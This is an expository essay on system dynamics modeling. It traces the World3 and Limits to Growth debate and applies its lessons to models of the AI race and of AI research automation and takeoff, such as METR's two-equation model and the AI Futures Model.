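# What the World3 debate teaches about modeling the AI race

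## Stocks, flows and feedback: the background

System dynamics is a method of simulating how quantities such as population, money or factory capacity change when each affects the others. Its best-known product is World3, the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972). The book warned that if growth went on unchanged, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years, and population and industry would then fall. Researchers now build similar models of artificial intelligence, in which AI speeds up AI research, companies and states compete to develop it, and regulators respond late. The long argument over World3 bears on whether a government, a company or a campaigner can learn what to do from such simulations, because many of the objections to World3 also apply to the newer models.

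Jay Forrester, the engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who founded the method, thought that decision-makers could not avoid using models. He wrote in *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* (1971) that every law already rests on somebody's mental picture of how society works. People tend to get the parts of that picture roughly right but misjudge what happens when the parts interact. A computer can work out the interaction without error, but it cannot correct the assumptions, and Forrester granted that a model is only as good as the expertise behind it.

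### A data center in one equation

Suppose a company owns data centers with a capacity of 1,000 megawatts, measured by the electricity they draw. It sells computing, and each year it spends enough of the revenue on new chips to add 40 percent to what it has. Chips last five years on average, so each year it also scraps a fifth. One line of arithmetic gives the next year's capacity:

capacity next year = capacity now + 0.4 × capacity now − capacity now ÷ 5

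This is a difference equation, which computes the next value of a quantity from its present value. In the first year the company adds 400 megawatts and scraps 200, which leaves 1,200. In the second it adds 480 and scraps 240, which leaves 1,440. In the third it adds 576 and scraps 288, which leaves 1,728.

Capacity here is a stock, a quantity that accumulates over time. Installation and scrapping are flows, the rates at which the stock rises or falls. Investment creates a reinforcing loop, because more capacity earns more revenue to pay for further capacity. Scrapping creates a balancing loop, because a larger stock loses more chips each year, which slows its growth. With these numbers the reinforcing loop is stronger, so capacity grows by 20 percent a year. *The Nature of Exponential Growth*, the opening chapter of *The Limits to Growth*, describes the world's factories and machines in the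 same way, with investment adding to the stock of capital and depreciation reducing it.

The 40 percent and the five years are parameters, numbers that the modeler sets. Changing a parameter often changes only the pace of growth. If chips lasted four years, capacity would grow by 15 percent a year instead of 20. But if they lasted two and a half years, scrapping would equal installation and capacity would not grow at all.

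A model's structure is the set of variables it contains and the form of its equations. Suppose a government pays for 400 new megawatts every year, however much the company already owns. Investment is then exogenous, meaning the modeler sets it and nothing in the model affects it. This removes the reinforcing loop. Capacity still grows, but more slowly each year, and levels off at 2,000 megawatts, where the fifth of the stock lost each year equals the 400 megawatts added.

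A delay is a third kind of change. Suppose the company pays for its own chips again but waits a year for delivery, so that each year's additions are 40 percent of the capacity it had the year before. (Assume it also had 1,000 megawatts in the year before the start.)

| Version of the model | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment grows with capacity | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,440 | 1,728 |
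| Fixed investment from outside | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,360 | 1,488 |
| Investment grows with capacity, one-year delay | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,360 | 1,568 |

After one year, the three versions agree to the megawatt. After two years, the last two still agree, so an analyst with only those two years of data could not tell the version that leads to a plateau from the one that grows without end.

The delay also matters when somebody tries to stop growth. If the company places no more orders after year 3, capacity still climbs to about 1,800 megawatts in year 4, because 544 megawatts are already on the way and only 314 wear out. *The Limits to Growth* reports a similar calculation for the insecticide DDT. If the world had begun cutting DDT use in 1970 and reached zero in 2000, the amount in fish would have kept rising for more than ten years and returned to its 1970 level only in 1995. Controls introduced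 only after harm is visible therefore start late, and the harm keeps growing for some time afterward.

### Curves drawn by hand

In the data center, scrapping is always the same fraction of the stock. Few real relationships are that simple, and system dynamicists often have no formula for them. Instead they use a table function, which is a short list of paired values, or a curve, that links one variable to another. *A Table Function Example* (Lei and Choge, 2001), an MIT teaching note, uses rabbits that share one acre. Crowding kills rabbits, so the modeler lists a multiplier for the death rate at several densities. The multiplier is 1 at the normal density, 2 at four times that density, 5 at seven times and 10 at ten times.

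Those few numbers determine the final population. Each rabbit in the example has 1.5 offspring a year and lives four years under normal conditions, so births and deaths balance when the multiplier reaches 6. Joining the listed points with straight lines puts that balance at about 7.6 rabbits. If a modeler drew a steeper curve that reached 6 at a density of five, the population would settle at five.

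Someone could check the rabbit curve by counting rabbits. Forrester's first published world model has a similar curve for pollution, in which the death rate doubles once pollution is 20 times as severe as in 1970 and rises tenfold at 60 times, but nobody had observed the world at either level. The *Limits* team had the same problem when it linked pollution to life expectancy. It ran the model with several plausible curves, found that the overall pattern barely changed, and kept its best guess that pollution would have almost no effect at ten times the then-current level and a great effect at a hundred times.

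Current software still supports this practice. isee systems' *Graphical Function tab* describes a program in which the user sketches the curve by clicking and dragging on a grid. Sketching is quick, and a layperson can look at the curve and disagree with it. But a sketched curve is awkward to vary systematically. *Using Analytical Equations to Represent Nonlinear Relationships* proposes replacing such curves with standard formulas, partly to make sensitivity tests easier. These tests rerun the model with different parameters to see how much the results change. The paper's worked example is Forrester's world model.

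### From appliance factories to the world

System dynamics began with a problem at General Electric, where managers could not understand why their household appliance plants sometimes ran three or four shifts and a few years later dismissed half the staff. Forrester, who had designed radar controls and an early digital computer, took up the question after joining MIT's new management school in 1956. In *The beginning of system dynamics*, Forrester recalls asking how the company decided on hiring and inventories, then working out the consequences in a notebook with columns for inventories, employees and orders. The company's own rules could make employment swing up and down even if customers' orders never changed. Forrester's group soon had a programming language for such models, DYNAMO, and in 1969 Forrester applied the approach to the decline of American cities.

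In June 1970 Forrester attended a meeting in Berne of the Club of Rome, a private group that worried about population, resources and pollution. He sketched a model of the world on the flight home, according to American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* (2012). A refined version, World2, appeared in June 1971 in the book *World Dynamics*. It had five stocks: population, capital, natural resources, pollution, and the capital devoted to agriculture. Meanwhile, Forrester's former student Dennis Meadows led the team that built World3, a larger model with about 150 equations. *The Limits to Growth* appeared nine months after *World Dynamics*.

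Forrester had expected perhaps 200 readers for *World Dynamics*, which has 40 pages of equations in the middle. Newspapers and television covered it within weeks, and Forrester estimated that *The Limits to Growth* then drew about ten times as much attention. A technique for advising factory managers, who could check its results against their own order books, was now being used to make public statements about the coming century.

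### The AI race as a set of stocks

An AI race is a competition between companies or states to develop more capable AI first, which may make them less cautious. The competitors include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, several developers in China, and both countries' governments. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how competition can erode caution. When most of the reward is expected to go to the first company to reach a capability, a company can gain time by cutting its safety testing, and its competitors then cut theirs to keep up. All of them end up doing less safety work than they would have liked, and their relative positions barely change. Economists have long studied similar incentives in patent races. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) builds on that work by adding a shared hazard, so a company that races also puts its competitors at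 risk.

Much of this applies to AI development. Computing capacity is a stock that grows with investment and shrinks as hardware ages. Research adds to a second stock, capability, and safety research adds to a third, safety knowledge. The model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) has these parts and divides installed compute among customers, capability research and safety research. If more capable AI also does some of the research, capability contributes to its own growth, forming a reinforcing loop. Shortages counteract that growth. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a system dynamics diagram of two competing nations, includes the skilled workforce among the limits on growth and gives different inputs different delays.

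Fear of a rival creates another reinforcing loop. Donella Meadows, lead author of *The Limits to Growth*, used an arms race as a standard example in *The Unavoidable A Priori*, her essay on schools of modeling. Country B perceives that country A has more weapons and arms to close the gap, which gives A a reason to do the same. Lewis Fry Richardson had already put the idea into equations in which each side's arms grow with the other's stock and shrink with their own cost. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) cites Richardson's work as the direct ancestor of its own race between attackers and defenders.

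Such a loop responds to the perceived gap, which lags behind the actual one. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) considers companies whose most advanced systems stay hidden until release. A longer lag lets a company build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, and makes it more tempting to break an understanding that both will go slowly.

The translation works better for chips than for capability or fear. The chips in use next year are those in use now, plus deliveries, minus scrap. Capability and fear follow no such rule, since a rival can copy an algorithm without taking it away from its inventor, and a government can become alarmed overnight. American Scientist makes a related point about World3, where conservation laws constrain the equations for stocks and flows, but the auxiliary equations that carry information between them can take almost any form. Most of the model's complexity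 is in these auxiliary equations. In a model of the AI race, more of the important links are unconstrained, so the results depend more on the modeler's judgment.

### Predicting, explaining, comparing

People use models like this in three ways, and a model can work well for one use and fail at another. One use is to predict what will happen. The *Limits* team claimed to do this "only in the most limited sense of the word" and gave the example of a ball thrown straight up. Anyone can say that the ball will rise, slow down and fall, without knowing how high it will go or where it will land. The team wanted that general kind of knowledge about the world economy. But people know the ball will come down because they have watched many balls, and nobody has watched an AI race run to its end. The natural way to test a prediction, whether it gives a date or only the shape of a curve, is to compare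 it with later data.

Explaining why a pattern occurs is a different task. The notebook model of General Electric showed that the company's rules for hiring and inventories could produce waves of layoffs even without a business cycle to disturb demand. It did not show how much those rules contributed to the actual layoffs. An explanation needs evidence that the model's mechanism operates in the world and that a different mechanism would not have produced the same observations.

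A strategist mostly wants to compare actions. Forrester did so by rerunning World2 with one change at a time. In one run, the world uses natural resources 75 percent more slowly from 1970 on. This averts the resource shortage, but continued industrialization leads to a pollution crisis in which population falls to a sixth of its peak within 20 years. Computers can now also search for the best series of interventions. *SDGym* (Klu, Sethi and colleagues, 2023) connected system dynamics models to machine-learning programs that do this.

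How much accuracy a comparison needs depends on the decision. Donella Meadows distinguished between understanding a problem in general, choosing the direction of a policy and settling its details. She placed most system dynamics models at the first stage, where precise numbers are unnecessary. A model used to choose a direction should reproduce the real system's behavior under a variety of conditions and make clear why different policies lead to different results. A campaigner wondering whether to worry about racing at all needs less from a model than an official who must set a limit on computing capacity.

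A model that forecasts badly can sometimes still show which policy is better, because the same errors affect every option. But the ranking can change if the model is wrong about who pays for the chips. Suppose a government wants to slow the growth of the data centers and can either tax the company, so that it reinvests 30 percent instead of 40, or make it scrap chips after four years instead of five. In the first version of the model, the tax works better, leaving 1,331 megawatts after three years against 1,521 with early scrapping, and it would still work better if the company had started at twice the size. In the version where outside money pays for a fixed 400 megawatts a year, the tax changes nothing and capacity reaches 1,488, while early scrapping holds it to about 1,350. Without either policy, both versions give the same first-year figures, so those figures can't show which policy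 would work better.

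## How World3 produces growth, overshoot and decline

Like the data center equation, World3 adds and subtracts flows step by step, but for the whole world instead of one company. It begins with figures for 1900 and ends in 2100. American Scientist counts 12 equations for stocks and 21 for flows among the model's 150 or so. All quantities are global totals or averages, so the model has no countries, trade or wars. In *The Limits to Growth*, Meadows, Meadows and colleagues (1972) set out to learn how growth would end. Population and industry might level off below a limit, swing around it, or overshoot, which means growing past a sustainable level and then declining.

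### People, land, pollution and resources

The team published the full equations in a technical report in 1974, and the website of the software package WorldDynamics lists them with their tables. Population consists of four stocks, for people aged 0 to 14, 15 to 44, 45 to 64, and 65 or over. Births add to the youngest group, aging moves people up, and deaths remove them at every age. Only people aged 15 to 44 have children, so a baby born today adds nothing to births for 15 years. Deaths depend on life expectancy, which is a product:

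life expectancy = normal life expectancy × food factor × health factor × pollution factor × crowding factor

Each factor comes from a table function or a short formula that uses one. The food factor is 1 when people have just enough food to subsist, 1.2 when they have twice as much and 0 when they have none. The pollution factor, for which the team used its best guess, is 0.99 at ten times the 1970 pollution level and 0.2 at a hundred times.

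Food output is the area of farmland times the yield per hectare, minus losses. Farmers can increase both area and yield, but at a rising cost. Opening up a hectare costs $50 when all the potential farmland is still available, $1,500 when half remains and $7,400 when a tenth remains. Spending $40 a year per hectare on inputs such as fertilizer triples the yield, while spending $1,000 increases it tenfold. Erosion and growing cities reduce the area of farmland.

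Industry and farming also release long-lived pollutants such as lead, mercury and stable pesticides. These appear in the environment after a delay, and the environment then slowly absorbs them. The more pollution there is, the longer absorption takes. At 251 times the 1970 level, the half-life is 11 times as long as in 1970. With the model's values, total absorption never reaches 25 times its 1970 rate, however much pollution accumulates. If pollutants appear faster than that, the balancing loop can't stop pollution from rising.

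World3 treats all metals and fuels as a single stock of nonrenewable resources that never refills. Annual use equals population multiplied by use per person, which rises with industrial output per person. The index of use per person is 1 at the 1970 world average output of about $230 a year and rises to 7 at the American level of about $1,600, where it levels off. Industrial growth therefore depletes resources faster even if population stays constant.

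### Industrial capital

The world's factories and machines are the stock that drives most of the others. Four equations govern them:

capital next year = capital now + investment − depreciation

depreciation = capital ÷ average lifetime

investment = industrial output × share left for investment

industrial output = capital × (1 − share of capital that goes to obtaining resources) ÷ capital-output ratio

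The capital-output ratio is the number of dollars of capital it takes to produce one dollar of output a year. (World3 also has a factor for machines that stand idle for lack of workers.) Write K for capital, L for its lifetime, i for the share of output left for investment, R for the share of capital that goes to obtaining resources, and v for the capital-output ratio. The four lines then combine into one:

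growth rate of K = i(1 − R)/v − 1/L

The reinforcing loop adds industrial capital at a rate of i(1 − R)/v, where i is the fraction of industrial output reinvested in industry, R is the fraction of capital used to extract resources, and v is the capital-output ratio. The balancing loop removes capital at a rate of 1/L, where L is its average lifetime. Depletion affects industry by raising R. As ores get poorer and wells get deeper, extraction takes more of the world's machinery, leaving less to make everything else.

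Industrial capital lasts 14 years on average in both the original model and the 2004 version, which the software company Wolfram has built into a library. Wolfram lists the share of industrial output that goes to consumption as 43 percent. Farming and services each take 10 percent when food and services per person match what people at that income want, and each share rises to 20 percent when people have only half of what they want. Investment gets the rest, which is 37 percent when nothing is short.

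Suppose it takes three dollars of capital to produce a dollar of output a year. World3's table for R then gives these growth rates:

| Resources left, compared with 1900 | Share of capital that goes to obtaining resources | Growth of industrial capital per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60 percent or more | 5 percent | 4.6 percent |
| 50 percent | 10 percent | 4.0 percent |
| 40 percent | 20 percent | 2.7 percent |
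| 30 percent | 50 percent | −1.0 percent |
| 20 percent | 70 percent | −3.4 percent |

Capital stops growing while about a third of the resources are still in the ground, because extraction by then ties up about 42 percent of capital. Output falls before capital does, because the same stock of machines produces three-eighths less when the share used for extraction rises from 20 to 50 percent. Shortages also reduce investment. If food and services fall to half of what people want, farming and services together take up 40 percent of output instead of 20, and investment drops from 37 percent to 17. Capital would then shrink by 2.6 percent a year even with 40 percent of the resources left.

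In the model, about 95 percent of the resources of 1900 remained in 1970. The world had therefore experienced only the flat part of this curve, where extraction takes 5 percent of capital regardless of the remaining stock. The team had to estimate the rest of the curve, and the model's decline comes entirely from that part.

### How long a reserve lasts

Part of the book's argument needs no computer. Suppose a reserve would last s years at today's rate of use, u, and that use grows at a rate g. After t years, annual use is u·e^(gt). Adding up all use from now until year T gives u(e^(gT) − 1)/g. The reserve runs out when this total equals s·u, and solving for T gives

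T = ln(1 + gs)/g

If use grows 4 percent a year, a reserve that would last 250 years at constant use lasts about 60 years, and one twice as large lasts about 76. Doubling the reserve therefore adds only about 16 years, compared with 250 at constant use. At a growth rate of g, doubling a reserve never adds more than ln 2/g years, the time in which annual use doubles, which is about 17 years at 4 percent.

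Meadows and colleagues calculated how long chromium would last, choosing it because it had one of the longest-lasting reserves on their list. Known reserves would last 420 years at the current rate of use, but 95 years if use grew by 2.6 percent a year. With the same growth, five times the reserves would last 154 years. The team built a separate model in which rising costs led buyers to use less chromium and switch to other metals, while mining technology improved. In that model chromium lasted 125 years, or 145 with double the reserves.

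The formula is exact for a fixed stock and steady growth, but published reserves grow with exploration, because they include only what companies have found and can extract at a profit. *A Synopsis*, the summary by Meadows, Randers and Meadows of their 2004 update, acknowledges that the ratio of known fossil fuel reserves to production rose between 1970 and 2000, despite the vast amounts burned in between. World3 therefore needs an estimate of everything that people could ever extract. The team chose a 250-year supply at 1970 rates of use, and considered that optimistic.

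The same arithmetic shows how much warning the economy gets. If resource use grows by 4 percent a year from 1970, the stock takes 39 years to fall to 60 percent of its 1900 level. Until then, extraction takes its usual 5 percent of capital, and the economy shows no sign of a shortage. Extraction's share then rises to half of all capital in only 13 years, as the stock falls to 30 percent. This 13-year warning is shorter than the average life of a factory. Doubling the resources delays the start of the rise by 16 years but does not lengthen the warning. In World3 itself, the warning lasts longer because growth slows as extraction takes more capital.

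### The standard run

For the standard run, the team assumed no great change in people's values or in how the economy works. Population rises from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 3.5 billion in 1970 because death rates fall faster than birth rates. Industrial output per person grows exponentially, and each year a larger population uses more resources per person.

The investment loop is the first to switch from growth to decline. Extraction takes up more and more capital until investment no longer covers depreciation, and industrial capital begins to shrink. Farming and services then decline too, because they have come to depend on industry for fertilizer, pesticides, hospital equipment and energy. Population keeps growing for a while, then falls as shortages of food and health care raise the death rate. The book gives no exact dates for these events but puts the end of growth well before 2100. In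 the 2004 version of the run, population peaks at more than seven billion around 2030.

According to Meadows and colleagues, a combination of rapid growth, a limit, and a late or mistaken response produces an overshoot. World3 contains many delays. A population can keep growing for up to 70 years after couples begin to have fewer than two children on average, because so many future parents are already alive. Rising incomes lead people to want smaller families, but the equations pass income through three successive averaging steps, so the change may take a generation or two. Some pollutants take 20 years to cause measurable harm.

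A delay matters more when growth is faster. During a 20-year delay, a stock that grows by 1 percent a year becomes 22 percent larger, while one that grows by 4 percent a year more than doubles. The book compares this to a driver who gets directions late and can drive safely only by slowing down.

In World3, decline results from delay combined with resource depletion and damage to farmland. The data center with fixed outside investment could level off because new chips kept replacing old ones, but nothing adds to World3's resource stock, so no positive rate of use can continue forever. During an overshoot, the world also uses up resources that would have supported a smaller economy for much longer. Intensive farming erodes farmland, and pollution reduces its fertility.

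### What happens when the limits move

The team next made the assumptions more favorable, one at a time. Each of the first four changes below stays in place in later runs.

| Change to the standard run | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| None | Scarce resources |
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Recycling and nuclear power cut the need for new resources per unit of output to a quarter | Pollution |
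| Pollution per unit of output falls to a quarter | Food shortage |
| Farmland yields twice as much | Pollution |
| Farmland yields twice as much, and parents have only the children they want | Scarce resources, pollution and food shortage together |

Doubling the resources lets industry grow until it releases more pollution than the environment can absorb. Cutting pollution per unit of output to a quarter solves this only until output has quadrupled, which takes 35 years at 4 percent growth. The team introduced most of these improvements in a single step in 1975, while industry kept growing every year. Growth therefore eventually overtakes each improvement, partly because of how the team chose to represent technology.

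Other World3 runs impose deliberate limits on growth. If births equal deaths from 1975 on but industry is free to grow, industry still exhausts resources and collapses. If investment also equals depreciation from 1985 on, the collapse does not happen, but output slowly declines as resources become scarce. The stable run combines constant population and capital with recycling, pollution control, soil protection, longer-lasting machines, and a shift from goods toward food and services. Average income settles at about $1,800 a year, three times the world average at the time and half the American average.

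The modelers held population constant by adding one link that sets births equal to deaths, a requirement they called "as mathematically simple as it is socially complicated." A less strict version relied on birth control, a desired family size of two and a fixed target for industrial output per person. It also reached a stable state, but with more people and fewer goods per person. When the team delayed the same policies until 2000, food and resources ran short before 2100. During the 25-year delay, the simulated world used about as many resources as it would otherwise have used in 125 years.

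Meadows and colleagues concluded from the whole set of runs that technology could postpone collapse but not prevent it as long as growth continued until something stopped it. They also concluded that a stable world was possible and that starting earlier would improve the chances of reaching one. They were confident because they thought the feedback loops would still produce a collapse if the numbers were different, although its date might change. They trusted each run only up to the point where growth ends, since people in a collapsing world would behave in ways that nobody had modeled.

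The stable runs show that certain goals are compatible under the model's assumptions, but not how a government could persuade people to have two children or companies to stop expanding. *The Limits to Growth* acknowledges that the model could not show how to reach a stable state. A strategist would need to know that too, because a policy's effect depends on whether people follow it.

### The versions of 1992 and 2004

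*Beyond the Limits* (1992) revised World3, and *Limits to Growth: The 30-Year Update* (2004) revised it again. American Scientist describes the changes to the model as subtle, but the argument changed more. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) argued that the world still had room to grow safely, while *Beyond the Limits* argued that it had already passed some of its limits.

*Update to Limits to Growth* (Branderhorst, 2020) uses short names for four of the 2004 book's ten scenarios, and these names are also needed for other comparisons. "Business as usual" is the standard run, and "business as usual 2" has twice the resources. Doubling the resources lets industry grow for 20 more years before pollution causes a sharp decline. This is close to the 17 years that the reserve formula gives at 4 percent growth.

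The "Comprehensive technology" scenario combines better pollution control, higher yields, soil protection and more efficient use of resources. These technologies help the economy, but they also take up capital. The population stabilizes below eight billion, but industrial output begins to fall around 2040 because holding off hunger, pollution and scarcity leaves too little to invest. Branderhorst describes this decline as moderate.

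In "stabilized world," people choose two-child families and modest material goals from 2002 on and also develop these technologies. Nearly eight billion people then live well, and the society lasts. If the same policies had begun in 1982, the population would have leveled off at just over six billion, with a slightly higher standard of living. Starting earlier gives a better result in both books. In 1972 the team calculated that its stabilizing policies would come too late if they began in 2000, but in the 2004 book a somewhat different set of policies still succeeded when it began in 2002.

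## Models of AI research that speeds itself up

World3's modelers added new technology by hand, switching on recycling or higher farm yields in a chosen year. In models of AI research, technology is a stock that grows inside the model. Researchers find ways to train a more capable AI on the same chips, the new AI takes over part of the research, and the next improvement arrives sooner. A balancing loop works against this reinforcing one, because the easy discoveries come first and each further improvement takes more research than the last. Which loop is stronger depends a good deal on what extra researchers, human or AI, can achieve while chips are scarce.

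### Two equations

Thomas Kwa of METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do, published a small version of the loop in February 2026. The model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* has eight parameters and two equations:

S′ = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = 1 ÷ (1 + (E ÷ CS)^v)

S is the efficiency of a developer's software. If a new training method produces the same AI with half the computation, S doubles. S′ is how much S rises per year. C is the developer's computing power, and C times S is its effective compute, which stands for the capability of its best AI. L is the labor of its human researchers.

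The second equation gives f, the share of research tasks that AI can do. E is the effective compute at which this share reaches one half, and v sets how fast it rises. The share follows a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and approaches 100 percent but never reaches it. This curve serves the same purpose as a table function in World3. METR chose it because it is the simplest curve that stays between 0 and 1, and it seemed plausible that, once AI does most of the work, each gain in capability automates a constant fraction of what is left. METR put f at 25 to 50 percent in January 2026, so nobody had yet observed the upper half of the curve.

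The first equation represents automation by dividing L by 1 − f. The model assumes that people stop doing whatever AI can do and spread themselves over the remaining tasks. If AI does half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many people. The model also assumes that AI finishes its share so quickly that nobody waits for it, and that extra work on one task can't make up for missing work on another. The pace of research then depends entirely on the tasks left to humans. The part of a job that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole job can get, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law.

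The exponents α and ζ determine how much research output rises with labor and computing power. With α = 0.2, doubling labor raises output by 15 percent. With ζ = 0.7, doubling computing power raises it by 62 percent. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, a constant research effort would make software grow by a constant percentage, like the data center that reinvests its revenue. If β is 0.65, each doubling of S cuts the percentage growth from the same effort by 36 percent.

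METR ran the model many times with values drawn from ranges, which it calls educated guesses based on other models and on asking around.

| Quantity | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Human labor, L | Doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10 percent a year |
| Computing power, C | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then 2-fold in 2030, slowing to 1.25-fold by 2058 |
| Growth of software efficiency, S | 5-fold a year in January 2026 |
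| α + ζ | 0.8 to 1, of which α makes up 12 to 35 percent |
| β | 0.3 to 1 |
| 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |

A developer doesn't forget its algorithms, so nothing subtracts from S, and the balancing loop can slow the growth of software but not reverse it. Unlike industrial capital in World3, effective compute falls only if the modeler makes C fall.

### What automating the work adds

Suppose α is 0.2 and 1/v is 2.85, the middle of its range. The two equations then give these figures:

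| Share of research automated | Effective labor | Research output, same chips | Effective compute needed, relative to half automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | – |
| 50 percent | 2 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 90 percent | 10 | 1.6 | 520 |
| 99 percent | 100 | 2.5 | 490,000 |
| 99.9 percent | 1,000 | 4.0 | 350 million |

Automating 90 percent of research tasks has the same effect as hiring ten times as many people, but research output rises only about 1.6-fold. At 99 percent automation, effective labor is 100 times as large, but output is only about 2.5 times as large. Output grows much less than labor because the extra workers mostly wait for experiments, which need chips.

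The last column shows how much more effective compute each step takes. Going from 90 to 99 percent automation takes more than 900 times as much. But software and hardware together were multiplying effective compute by about 13 each year at the start of 2026. At that rate, going from 50 to 99 percent takes about five years, which is why the model's middle forecast for 99 percent automation falls in 2032.

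Most of the speed-up in the model therefore comes from growth in computing power, which the modeler supplies as an input, and only a small part comes from automation. In most of METR's runs, research output in 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times its 2026 level. By then, computing power has grown about a thousandfold on the assumed path, and that growth alone raises output more than a hundredfold when ζ is 0.7. Increasing automation from 37.5 percent to 99.9 percent raises output less than fourfold.

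### When growth accelerates

Exponential growth means a constant percentage each year. Growth accelerates if the percentage itself rises. Dividing the first equation by S gives that percentage:

growth rate of S = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ ÷ S^β

Write g_L, g_C and g_S for the growth rates of labor, computing power and software. Working out how each factor changes over time shows that growth accelerates when

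αg_L + ζg_C + αvf(g_C + g_S) > βg_S

The left side contains everything that speeds research up (more people, chips, and automation), and the right side is the drag from ideas getting harder to find. The rates are continuous, so fivefold growth in a year counts as 161 percent. With values near the middle of the ranges (α = 0.2, ζ = 0.7, β = 0.65, 1/v = 2.85 and f = 37.5 percent), the terms for January 2026 are as follows:

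| Cause | Change in the growth rate of software, per year |
|---|---|
| More human researchers | +14 percent |
| More computing power | +67 percent |
| More automation | +7 percent |
| Ideas harder to find | −105 percent |
| Total | −17 percent |

Software would still improve very quickly, but by a smaller percentage each year. If β were 0.5 instead of 0.65, the total would be +7 percent and growth would accelerate for a time.

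Holding people and chips constant shows whether the loop can sustain itself. The condition for acceleration then reduces to αvf > β, and since f can't exceed 1, αv must be greater than β. With the middle values, doubling S near full automation raises research output by only 5 percent, but keeping the growth rate constant would require a 57 percent increase. Even the most favorable values in METR's ranges don't meet the condition, because αv is at most 0.23 and β is at least 0.3.

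METR attributes the absence of an explosion in its runs to the shape of the automation curve, which it chose in order to be conservative, and to the lack of a separate term for skill in choosing experiments. The parameter ranges matter too, because the same equation would produce an explosion if v were large enough. The result therefore reflects METR's assumptions and isn't evidence that no explosion will happen.

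### Coding, taste and full automation

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, built a much larger model with 33 parameters, the *AI Futures Model* (2025). The model divides the future into three stages. The same formulas apply in all three stages, but different parts of them matter as AI improves.

The first stage automates coding and ends with an Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would give up its human programmers to keep. The model divides coding tasks of varying difficulty between programmers and AI, and the share that AI can do again follows an S-shaped curve as its capabilities improve. The curve levels off toward 105 percent instead of 100, so AI can do every task at some finite level of capability. Coding labor and computing power together produce experiments. The two are complements, meaning that each is less useful without the other,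 and even an unlimited supply of programmers would speed up research by only a limited amount. To estimate how capable an Automated Coder must be, the original version extrapolated the time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. The August 2026 version can also use company revenue or the speed-up that programmers get from AI.

In the second stage, AI learns to choose the experiments. This skill, called research taste, covers setting directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Total research effort is the number of experiments multiplied by the average taste of those who choose them. In the original version, the best human researchers get about 3.7 times as much from an experiment as the median researcher does. AI replaces the weakest human researchers first, so average taste rises slowly until everyone relies on the AI, then faster. The stage ends with a Superhuman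 AI Researcher, which matches the best human and can do all the research.

The third stage models AI that improves itself without human help until it nears the limits of intelligence. This stage has three main milestones. The first is an AI researcher that is twice as far above the company's best human researcher as that person is above the median one. The second is an AI that is at least as good as top experts at virtually all intellectual work. The third is superintelligence, which is twice as far above the best humans at virtually all such work as they are above the median professional. Some runs get from the Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence in months. In others, self-improvement slows down, and further progress requires more chips.

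Which of these outcomes occurs depends on taste. The shortage of chips limits what extra coders can add, which is why labor has such a small exponent in METR's model. Better taste makes every experiment more valuable, even when chips limit the number of experiments, so the whole gain reaches research output. Suppose taste rises in proportion to effective compute raised to the power m. If chips are constant and coding is no longer a bottleneck, growth accelerates when m is greater than β. This condition has the same form as METR's, with m in place of αv.

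The AI Futures Project calls this result a taste-only singularity, which occurs in 38 percent of the runs that use the estimates of Eli Lifland, one of the modelers. In the median case, taste alone would make each doubling of research speed take 20 percent longer than the last, so if one doubling took 12 months, the next two would take about 14 and 17. In 17 percent of the runs, each doubling takes at most 70 percent as long as the one before. If the first took 12 months, all the rest would occur within the next 28 months, unless research reached the limits of intelligence first. Small differences in m and β therefore determine whether successive doublings get shorter or longer. Nobody has yet seen AI choose experiments better than the best humans over a long period.

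The original model left out a delay that slows the loop down. A better algorithm doesn't improve a finished AI. The developer has to train a new one, which takes time. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added the training run to the model and got fewer very fast explosions. Late chip deliveries slowed the data center in the same way.

### Bringing in hardware and the economy

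Both models are narrower versions of Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, which covered more of the world. Davidson started from an estimate of the computation needed to train an AI that could do all intellectual work. Earlier forecasts had assumed that chips and algorithms would improve at steady rates until training runs became large enough. Davidson made those rates depend on research spending and let AI do part of the research. His best guess was that an AI able to do all intellectual work would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as one able to do a fifth of it. In his simulations, AI's contribution to research made the move from a fifth of the work to all of it about two and a half times as fast.

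The research group Epoch AI extended this approach to the world economy in *GATE* (2025). One part of the model turns investment into effective compute, a second turns effective compute into automated work, and a third turns automated work into economic output, some of which pays for more investment. The equation for computing power is nearly the one for the data center:

compute next year = compute now + spending on chips × computing power per dollar − 0.3 × compute now

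The model loses 30 percent of its computing power a year, because chips fail and soon become obsolete. Better hardware affects only the chips that people buy from then on, but better software improves every chip already running. *GATE* has separate equations for the two kinds of progress. The one for software is

growth rate of S = θ × I^λ ÷ S^φ

Here I is spending on software research, and θ sets the overall pace. λ corresponds to the labor and compute exponents in METR's model, and φ corresponds to β. Progress accelerates when λ times the growth rate of spending is greater than φ times the growth rate of software. A further factor slows progress as software nears a ceiling that the user can set.

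The loop is longer than in the other models because the money comes from the economy, so AI has to do useful work before its output can pay for more research. The automation rule also differs. With a 10,000-fold gap in effective compute between the start and the end of automation, each tenfold increase automates another quarter of the tasks that people did at the start. Unlike METR's model, this one has no long tail of tasks that are hard to automate, and the last task is automated at a definite point.

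*GATE* also contains balancing loops that the software models lack. Chip factories take about two years to build, and once expansion is fast, doubling its pace more than quadruples the cost of adding computing power. Heat sets a final limit, derived from 1 percent of the solar energy that reaches the Earth each year.

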